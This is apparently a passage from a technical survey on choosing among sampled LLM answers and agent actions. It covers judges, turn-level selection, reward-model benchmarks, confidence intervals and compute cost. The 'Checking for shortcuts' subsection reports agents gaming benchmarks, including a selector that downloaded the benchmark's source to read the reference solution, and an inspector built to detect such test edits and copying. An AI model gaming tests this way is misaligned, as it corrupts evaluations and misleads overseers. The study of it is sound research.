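Suvarna and colleagues had three models each produce 32 runs per task and then judge all three pools. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B have nine billion parameters each, and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. The table shows the share of the gap that each judge recovered.

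| Benchmark | Runs produced by | Judge: Qwen3.5-9B | Judge: Tmax-9B | Judge: GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 31% | 53% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 22% | 23% | 72% |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 31% | 32% | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 45% | 65% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 44% | 47% | 52% |

The small models recovered 22% to 47% of the gap, and GLM-5.2 recovered 52% to 74%. In one task, only one of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 runs succeeded. When Qwen3.5-9B judged these runs, it rated 31 as successful and chose the correct one 3% of the time, no better than a random pick. GLM-5.2 identified the successful run.

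Using a strong model to choose among a weak agent's runs can give worse results than having the strong model attempt the task itself. When GLM-5.2 chose among 32 runs from Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen run succeeded on 64.6% of TBLite tasks and 44.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 72.8% and 62.3% when it attempted each task once. When it chose among its own runs, it recovered 74% of the gap on TBLite, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

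These judges read only text, and a log may not show whether a file has the right contents or a service is still running. When a long record is cut, the missing part may contain the decisive error. Suvarna and colleagues suggest letting the judge run its own tests in the final environment, which would combine run selection with the methods used to select programs.

### Choosing each action

Selecting among whole runs can't correct a mistake that an agent makes in every run. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, studied a method that selects an action at every turn instead. A generator proposes N possible actions, usually shell commands. A second model, the selector, reads the task, the record so far and all the proposals, then chooses the action most likely to make progress. The agent executes only that action, and both models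 receive the result before the next turn.

They tested the method on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, running each setting four times. The generators were K2-Horizon-375B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the table averages their results.

| Generator | No selection | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
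| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Selecting between two proposals per turn gave about the same results as no selection. Selecting among four or eight also shortened the runs by roughly 40% to 50%, mainly because the selectors tended to choose commands that edited files or ran tests over commands that only inspected files. K2-Horizon ran out of context less often, and Qwen3.6 submitted fewer wrong solutions.

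Small improvements at each turn can add up over a run. The value of an action is the agent's chance of eventual success if it takes that action and then continues without a selector. Bhandari and colleagues prove that selection improves overall performance if the chosen actions are worth more than random proposals, on average over the situations the agent encounters, so the selector can make some bad choices and still help. In a run of 40 turns where only final success counts, choices that add an average of 0.2 percentage points each raise the success rate by 8 points.

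However, the selector must choose an action before seeing its result, and apparent progress can mislead it. One task required a report that labelled its sources "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Five proposals wrote a script with the right labels but did not run it, and a sixth wrote a correct script and ran it. Kimi-K3 instead chose a proposal whose script used "a", "b" and "c", partly because the proposal also ran the script. The agent failed the task in that run, although the generator had passed it in all four runs without a selector.

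Both selectors were stronger than the generators, so the gains may come largely from a stronger model's guidance. In public evaluations with different agent software, Kimi-K3 alone solves about 88% of these tasks, more than any combination in the experiment. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test a selector weaker than the generator, or a model that selects its own actions.

### Checking for shortcuts

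A selector that rewards progress might favour actions that pass the final tests without solving the task. To check for this, Bhandari and colleagues had a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash inspect all 2,300 passing runs. The model could search the full record, the tests and the reference solution. It flagged edits to the tests, changes to the recorded result, copying from the reference solution and answers fetched from outside.

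The inspector flagged shortcuts in 4 of the 430 passing runs without selection (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 with selection (0.7%). Shortcuts therefore can't explain the gains unless the inspector missed many of them. The inspector came from the same model family as one of the selectors, so the two might overlook the same shortcuts.

In one flagged run, the task was ambiguous, and the selector chose a command that searched online for the benchmark's source code because the code probably defined the expected answer. Over the next few turns, it chose commands that downloaded the code and read the reference solution. A developer can reduce the risk of such shortcuts by blocking access to this material and telling the selector which methods are not allowed.

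### Actions that can't be undone

Selecting among whole agent runs requires executing all of them, usually in separate copies of the environment. Benchmarks provide these copies, but an agent working on someone's own computer usually has only one environment. Running the attempts one after another doesn't solve the problem, because each attempt changes the files that the next one starts from.

Discarding a run also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. If eight runs each send an email or place an order, choosing the best run leaves seven unwanted emails or orders. Turn-level selection avoids this duplication because the agent executes only one of the proposed actions. But that action may still be irreversible, and the selector must choose it before seeing its result. In a safer design, the agent prepares several drafts in an isolated copy, the selector picks one, and the system asks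 for approval before sending it.

### The AI co-scientist's tournament

A pipeline usually can't test a research hypothesis, and checking one in a laboratory may take months. Google's AI co-scientist, built on Gemini 2.0, uses a tournament to decide which hypotheses to show to scientists (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025).

A scientist gives the system a research goal, and it generates hypotheses and reviews them. Each new hypothesis enters the tournament with an Elo rating of 1,200. For highly rated hypotheses, the judge simulates a debate over several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-rated ones get a single comparison. The system tends to match similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly rated ones. It also writes improved versions of the top-rated hypotheses and enters them in the tournament. Elo ratings are convenient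 here because new hypotheses keep arriving during the tournament.

The ratings rose as the system spent more computation on a goal, but the same system produced both the hypotheses and the ratings. If the judge gives higher ratings to hypotheses that sound ambitious, repeated revision can raise their ratings without making them more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues also compared ratings with correctness on GPQA's hardest questions. Higher-rated answers were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. This is independent evidence about the ratings, but only for questions with known answers.

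Scientists also tested some of the proposals in the laboratory. Several drugs that the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells, and some of its suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis showed promise in tests on lab-grown liver tissue. The system's explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a result that a research group had found but not yet published.

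These checks show that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but not that the tournament identifies the best ones, because specialists helped choose which drugs to test and the experiments didn't compare high-rated proposals with low-rated ones. To evaluate the tournament, researchers could test hypotheses from across the rating scale without telling the experimenters the ratings.

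## Testing a selector and counting its cost

A fair test gives every selector the same saved candidates, since two newly sampled pools can differ by chance. It also compares the selector with simpler methods on those candidates and measures all the compute used to generate and select each answer.

### A test protocol

1. Collect labelled prompts that resemble those the system will receive, leaving out any used to tune the selector.
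2. Draw N candidates per prompt once and save them all, including empty and badly formatted ones.
3. Mark each candidate right or wrong.
4. Measure the accuracy of a random pick, majority vote, the selector and an oracle on these pools.
5. Repeat the comparison on the mixed pools alone, and split those by whether correct answers make up more or less than half the candidates.

The accuracy of a random pick is the average share of correct candidates, so measuring it needs no extra sampling. The share of the gap recovered is 0% for a selector that matches the random pick's accuracy and 100% for one that matches the oracle's. If the selector returns nothing, the prompt counts as a failure.

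The table shows invented results for 100 prompts. In each of the ten minority pools, one wrong answer is the most common.

| Kind of pool | Prompts | Random pick | Majority vote | Selector A | Selector B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Mixed, correct majority | 20 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Mixed, correct minority | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
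| All wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 80 | 80 | 83 | 90 |

Selector A is right on 80% of prompts, three points above a single sample, and it finds a correct answer in 80 of the 90 pools that contain one. But in 60 of those pools every answer is correct, so any choice would succeed. On the 30 mixed pools, A succeeds 20 times, as often as a majority vote, which needs no scoring, and where correct answers are a minority it does worse than a random pick. Selector B is only three points better than A overall, but it succeeds on seven of the ten pools where correct answers are a minority and the vote always fails. Korman's inverse model showed the same pattern on GSM8K, beating the vote only where correct answers were a minority.

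On Yang and colleagues' saved pools of three programs, choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Using the model's own judgment, with the first nonempty program as a fallback, gave 437. The difference was 3.2 points overall but about 16 points on the 98 mixed pools, where selection by public examples was correct 94 times and the judge was correct 78 times.

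Small rules, such as how to break ties, also affect the results, so a developer should fix them before looking at the scores. In *Selecting or Solving?*, a study of answering questions about videos, one verifier's margin shifted by up to 1.2 points depending on how the majority vote broke ties. Yang and colleagues point out that a vote between two candidates can't improve on the first one if ties go to the earlier answer.

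### Confidence intervals

The prompts are the independent units in a test of a selector. Sixteen candidates for each of 100 prompts are not 1,600 independent observations, because the candidates for a hard prompt tend to all be wrong.

The standard error for one selector with accuracy a on n prompts is √(a(1 − a)/n). Selector A's 80% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%. Drawing ten pools for every prompt lowers the standard error only to 3.8 points, if A's chance of success on each kind of prompt is the one in the table. Treating the 1,000 pools as independent would give 1.3 points, about a third of the correct standard error.

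Comparing two selectors on the same prompts removes much of the noise. Only prompts where one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. If b prompts favour the first selector and c favour the second, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Selector B beats the vote on seven prompts and loses on four, so its lead is 3 points with a standard error of 3.3. The 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to +9.5 points. By an exact McNemar test, a fair coin would split eleven disagreements at least as unevenly as seven to four 55% of the time. With the same rates of winning and losing, the developer would need about 470 prompts for the interval to exclude zero. The split by minority needs even more prompts, since seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%.

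The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of measures that have no simple formula for it, such as the share of the gap recovered. A program draws 100 prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's candidates and results together, and recomputes the measure. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the values. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) also repeats the selection in every resample. It studies how to choose training data from a pool in which answers to different prompts compete. Ordinary best-of-N chooses within each prompt, so the developer needs to repeat the selection only if it depends on something fitted to the whole set, such as a threshold or the pool size.

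A developer who tests 20 useless selectors at the 5% significance level should expect about one to pass by chance. Yang and colleagues made 44 comparisons with single attempts and corrected for the number of comparisons. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rise from 46 to 52 correct answers on 60 mathematics problems had a p-value of 0.031 before the correction but was not significant after it.

### Selecting or solving

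A strong verifier can beat the majority vote without being good at selection, because it may work out the answer itself and then pick the candidate that matches. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two abilities using multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model then watched the video and picked an answer.

The first control is strict candidates-only scoring, which gives a verifier credit for a correct answer only if at least one candidate proposed it. On TempCompass, one of the five benchmarks, strict scoring lowered the accuracy of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 by 3.9 points. A pipeline that makes the verifier return a candidate's number applies this rule automatically.

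Strict scoring doesn't catch a verifier that solves the question and finds its answer already in the pool. The second control, the Selection Increment, therefore subtracts the verifier's own ability:

Selection Increment = accuracy when choosing among the candidates − accuracy with the candidates withheld

The table compares five verifiers on the same pools of sampled answers to Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 six-option reasoning questions. A single sample was correct 55.6% of the time, majority vote 58.9% and an oracle 78.8%. The third column adds the increment to the verifier's accuracy alone.

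| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy choosing | Selection Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.7% | 56.4% | 28.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | 19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | 17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 7.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained the least from seeing the candidates but was the only one of the five to beat the vote clearly. Qwen3.5-27B gained the most, partly because a 1,024-token limit cut short its attempts to solve the questions alone. In another measurement, its accuracy when choosing was 58.95%, level with the vote.

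A verifier can get a large increment without judging any answers. One that solved 27.7% of the questions alone but always copied the majority answer would score 58.9% here, an increment of 31.2 points. The increment is therefore useful only alongside the margin over the majority vote.

On TempCompass, Muse beat the vote by 7.9 points (87.2% against 79.2%), but its increment was −1.1 because it was more accurate when it answered the questions directly. The eight candidates therefore added computation without improving its accuracy. On VRBench, where the vote reached 91%, both Muse and GPT-5.6 Sol had positive increments but were less accurate than the vote.

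Strict scoring also reduces the best result on Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote, from 3.1 to 1.8 points. The smaller lead is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Badly formatted replies need checking too. Phi-3.5-Vision often returned a bare letter instead of the requested phrase, and in those replies it chose option A 7 to 32 points more often than A was correct. Its correctly formatted replies showed no significant preference for A, so dropping the badly formatted ones would have hidden the bias.

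### Do reward-model benchmarks predict best-of-N accuracy?

Benchmarks let developers compare reward models without sampling answers themselves. Many report pairwise accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026) also reports the stricter test of whether the preferred answer outranks all the alternatives. If a reward model judges each comparison correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it ranks a correct answer above three wrong ones only 73% of the time.

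*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is built around this kind of choice. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to find one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Across reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results. The relationship was weaker for IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, and PopQA, which tests factual recall.

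A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation between reward models unexplained, so the benchmark is better at ruling out poor models than at ranking the best ones. A model with a higher average can also be worse at the relevant skill. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the published table, 84.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.5, but in mathematics it scored 77.6 to Gemini's 89.8.

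Other results are mixed:

- *Cheems* (2025) compared 26 open reward models by having each choose among 32 answers. Its own benchmark of human judgments on Chinese prompts predicted the results much better than the original RewardBench did. Versions of the benchmark labelled by GPT-4o also predicted them less well.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well benchmarks predict which reward model best suits individual users' preferences. The rank correlation with best-of-N results was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for each of two earlier ones.
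- An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), found that models with higher scores gave larger best-of-N gains in programming and mathematics.

The low correlations for personal preferences are uncertain. All the published values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison ranked only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

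A benchmark should also test the kind of decision the pipeline makes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on different targets. One version was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, with a pairwise accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version chose the best 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers that version chose had lower human ratings. Ranking answers to the same prompt matters for best-of-N, while comparing answers across prompts matters for filtering a dataset or accepting every answer above a fixed score.

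The final choice of selector still requires a test on the pipeline's own pools of sampled answers, because RewardBench 2 takes its answers from 20 models and from people, while a pipeline usually has to tell apart similar answers from one model.

### Counting generation and judging together

The number of calls is a poor measure of cost, because a judge may read thousands of tokens and write a few, while a generator does the opposite. Providers usually charge more for output than for input. The cost of a call is

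input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

and the cost of an answer is the sum over every call, including failed ones.

Suppose a model charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. To write a candidate, it reads a 1,000-token prompt and produces 2,200 tokens, of which the last 500 are the solution. This costs 1.2 cents. To compare two candidates, the judge reads the prompt and both solutions, 2,000 tokens in all, and writes 400 tokens. This costs 0.4 cents. If it read the full reasoning behind both candidates, the comparison would cost 0.74 cents.

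The judge's share of the total cost varies greatly. Yang and colleagues calculated that replacing the judge with a vote would save 12% to 21% of the cost of their mathematics pipelines, depending on the model. Each pipeline generated three candidates, so the judge cost 0.4 to 0.8 times as much as one candidate. In programming, replacing the judge with the public examples would save 12% to 49%, so the most expensive judge cost nearly as much as all three candidates combined.

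### Splitting a budget

At these prices, 50 cents can buy a large pool with little judging or a small pool with a lot of judging. The table shows the knockout formula's results for four ways to split this budget, assuming that single samples are correct 30% of the time and that the judge picks the correct candidate in 70% of comparisons. One column shows the results if repeated judgments of the same pair are independent, and the other shows them if those judgments always agree.

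| Candidates | Judgments per match | Total cost | Accuracy if repeats are independent | Accuracy if repeats always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 50.8 cents | 76% | 76% |
| 16 | 5 | 49.2 cents | 89% | 68% |
| 8 | 15 | 51.6 cents | 90% | 58% |
| 4 | 39 | 51.6 cents | 76% | 48% |

If repeats are independent, the best splits are in the middle. A pool of four contains a correct candidate only 76% of the time, and more judging cannot raise that figure. If repeats always agree, money spent on them is wasted and the largest pool is best. Real judges fall between the two columns because repetition reduces the variance of their errors much more than the bias. A developer can run the judge several times on a few dozen labelled pairs to see which column is closer.

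Few studies directly vary how calls are split between generating candidates and comparing them. Singh and colleagues tried pools of 8, 16 and 32 candidates with the same total number of calls, but they counted each comparison and each new candidate as one call, so the runs did not necessarily cost the same.

Buvanesh and colleagues compared two ways of scoring unfinished solutions, at similar dollar costs, in a search that drops the weakest before they use more tokens. DeepConf, which started with up to 256 solutions, scored them by the model's own token probabilities, which costs almost nothing. The other method had the model judge solutions in groups, and started with up to 128 to keep total costs in a similar range. The two reached similar peak accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but judging was at least 10 points better on LiveCodeBench v6. With 128 starting solutions,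 judging each up to three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across three datasets and two models.

Extra judging can also bring little or no improvement. On 292 mathematics pools, Yang and colleagues got 186 correct answers with the judge and 182 with a vote, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In programming, they considered calling the judge only when the public examples left a tie. Ties were so common that the pipeline would still have called the judge for 465 of 498 pools. It would have solved 452 tasks, one fewer than with the public examples alone.

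### One call to a stronger model

The same money may buy a single answer from a better model. The table shows results from Yang and colleagues on 60 mathematics problems, with costs calculated at DeepSeek's peak prices.

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer with revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, vote among three | 50 | $0.144 |
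| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge among three | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | **57** | $0.103 |

Opus was cheaper and more accurate than voting or judging with Flash. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, voting would cost 7.2 cents and judging 8.8 cents. Both would then be cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

In programming, a single attempt by Flash cost 1.3 cents, and no form of selection tested was more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B led Opus there, 97 to 93, only because the grading environment lacked numpy, a common mathematics library. Once numpy was available, the same Opus programs solved 99.

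Opus led by much more on agent tasks. It completed 148 of 160 app workflows, against 82 for the best low-cost setup, in which Flash drafted several plans and chose one before acting. For some of the other models, the plan-selection results mainly reflected whether the model could produce a usable plan. MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage on 159 of the 160 workflows, so its results don't show whether choosing among plans helps.

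### Longer reasoning and revision

The budget for several answers can instead go to one longer attempt by a reasoning model. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that lengthening one chain of reasoning eventually does worse than sampling several answers on the same budget. For agents, they cite a study in which higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Their own single attempts in mathematics could already use up to 131,072 tokens, so they didn't measure how much lengthening a short attempt helps.

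Revision can also spoil answers that were right. If the first answer is correct with probability p, and revision fixes a share r of wrong answers and spoils a share d of correct ones, then

gain = (1 − p)r − pd

which is positive when p is below r/(r + d). With r = 20% and d = 5%, revision adds 5 points at p = 60% but loses 2.5 points at p = 90%. Its value therefore falls as the model improves, unless the model also gets better at leaving correct answers alone.

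Yang and colleagues found that revision made little difference in mathematics or programming. Of Flash's two extra correct answers in the table, one came from a real repair and the other from filling in an empty reply. On app workflows, where actions change the environment, having Flash review its progress every two steps reduced the number of completed tasks from 78 to 55.

Combining revision with selection may work better, because the original winner stays in the pool. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's tests, the largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, where adding repairs raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 53.0% to 57.1%. On LiveCodeBench, repairs also solved some problems that every original candidate got wrong. But the repairs cost extra, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would beat selection from a larger pool at the same cost.

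### Merging candidates

Recursive self-aggregation (Venkatraman et al., 2025) replaces the whole pool in every round. The model reads a random group of candidates, often four, and writes a new solution that combines and improves them. It does this N times to make the next pool, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

Merging can lose a correct candidate that a selector would still have been able to choose. Singh and colleagues found that pass@N on LiveCodeBench fell steadily with each round of merging for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Suppose one of 16 candidates is correct, and the model writes 16 new solutions, each from a group of four candidates. On average, four groups contain the correct candidate. If the model produces a correct solution from such a group less than a quarter of the time, and never from the others, the expected number of correct candidates falls below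 one.

On LiveCodeBench v6, recursive self-aggregation never reached the 76% that V1 achieved by pairwise selection, although it used more calls.

Sampling a larger pool of answers can lower accuracy. In a ten-round test with GPT-OSS-20B, Buvanesh and colleagues found that raising the pool size from 8 to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 points and used about 16 times as much computation. On one problem, the model tried to call a tool in 5.8% of the first 128 answers, which the test did not allow. It copied this mistake into later answers, and by the last round 40% contained it.

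Selecting between rounds reversed the decline. After each round, the model scored all the candidates and passed only the better half to the next. Accuracy then rose with pool size, and on the problem with the forbidden tool calls it went from 40% to 87%. Singh and colleagues used a similar combination of selection and merging on AIME 2025, keeping the best eight of 16 candidates after every second round. This reached 93.3% accuracy in less time than merging alone needed for comparable accuracy.
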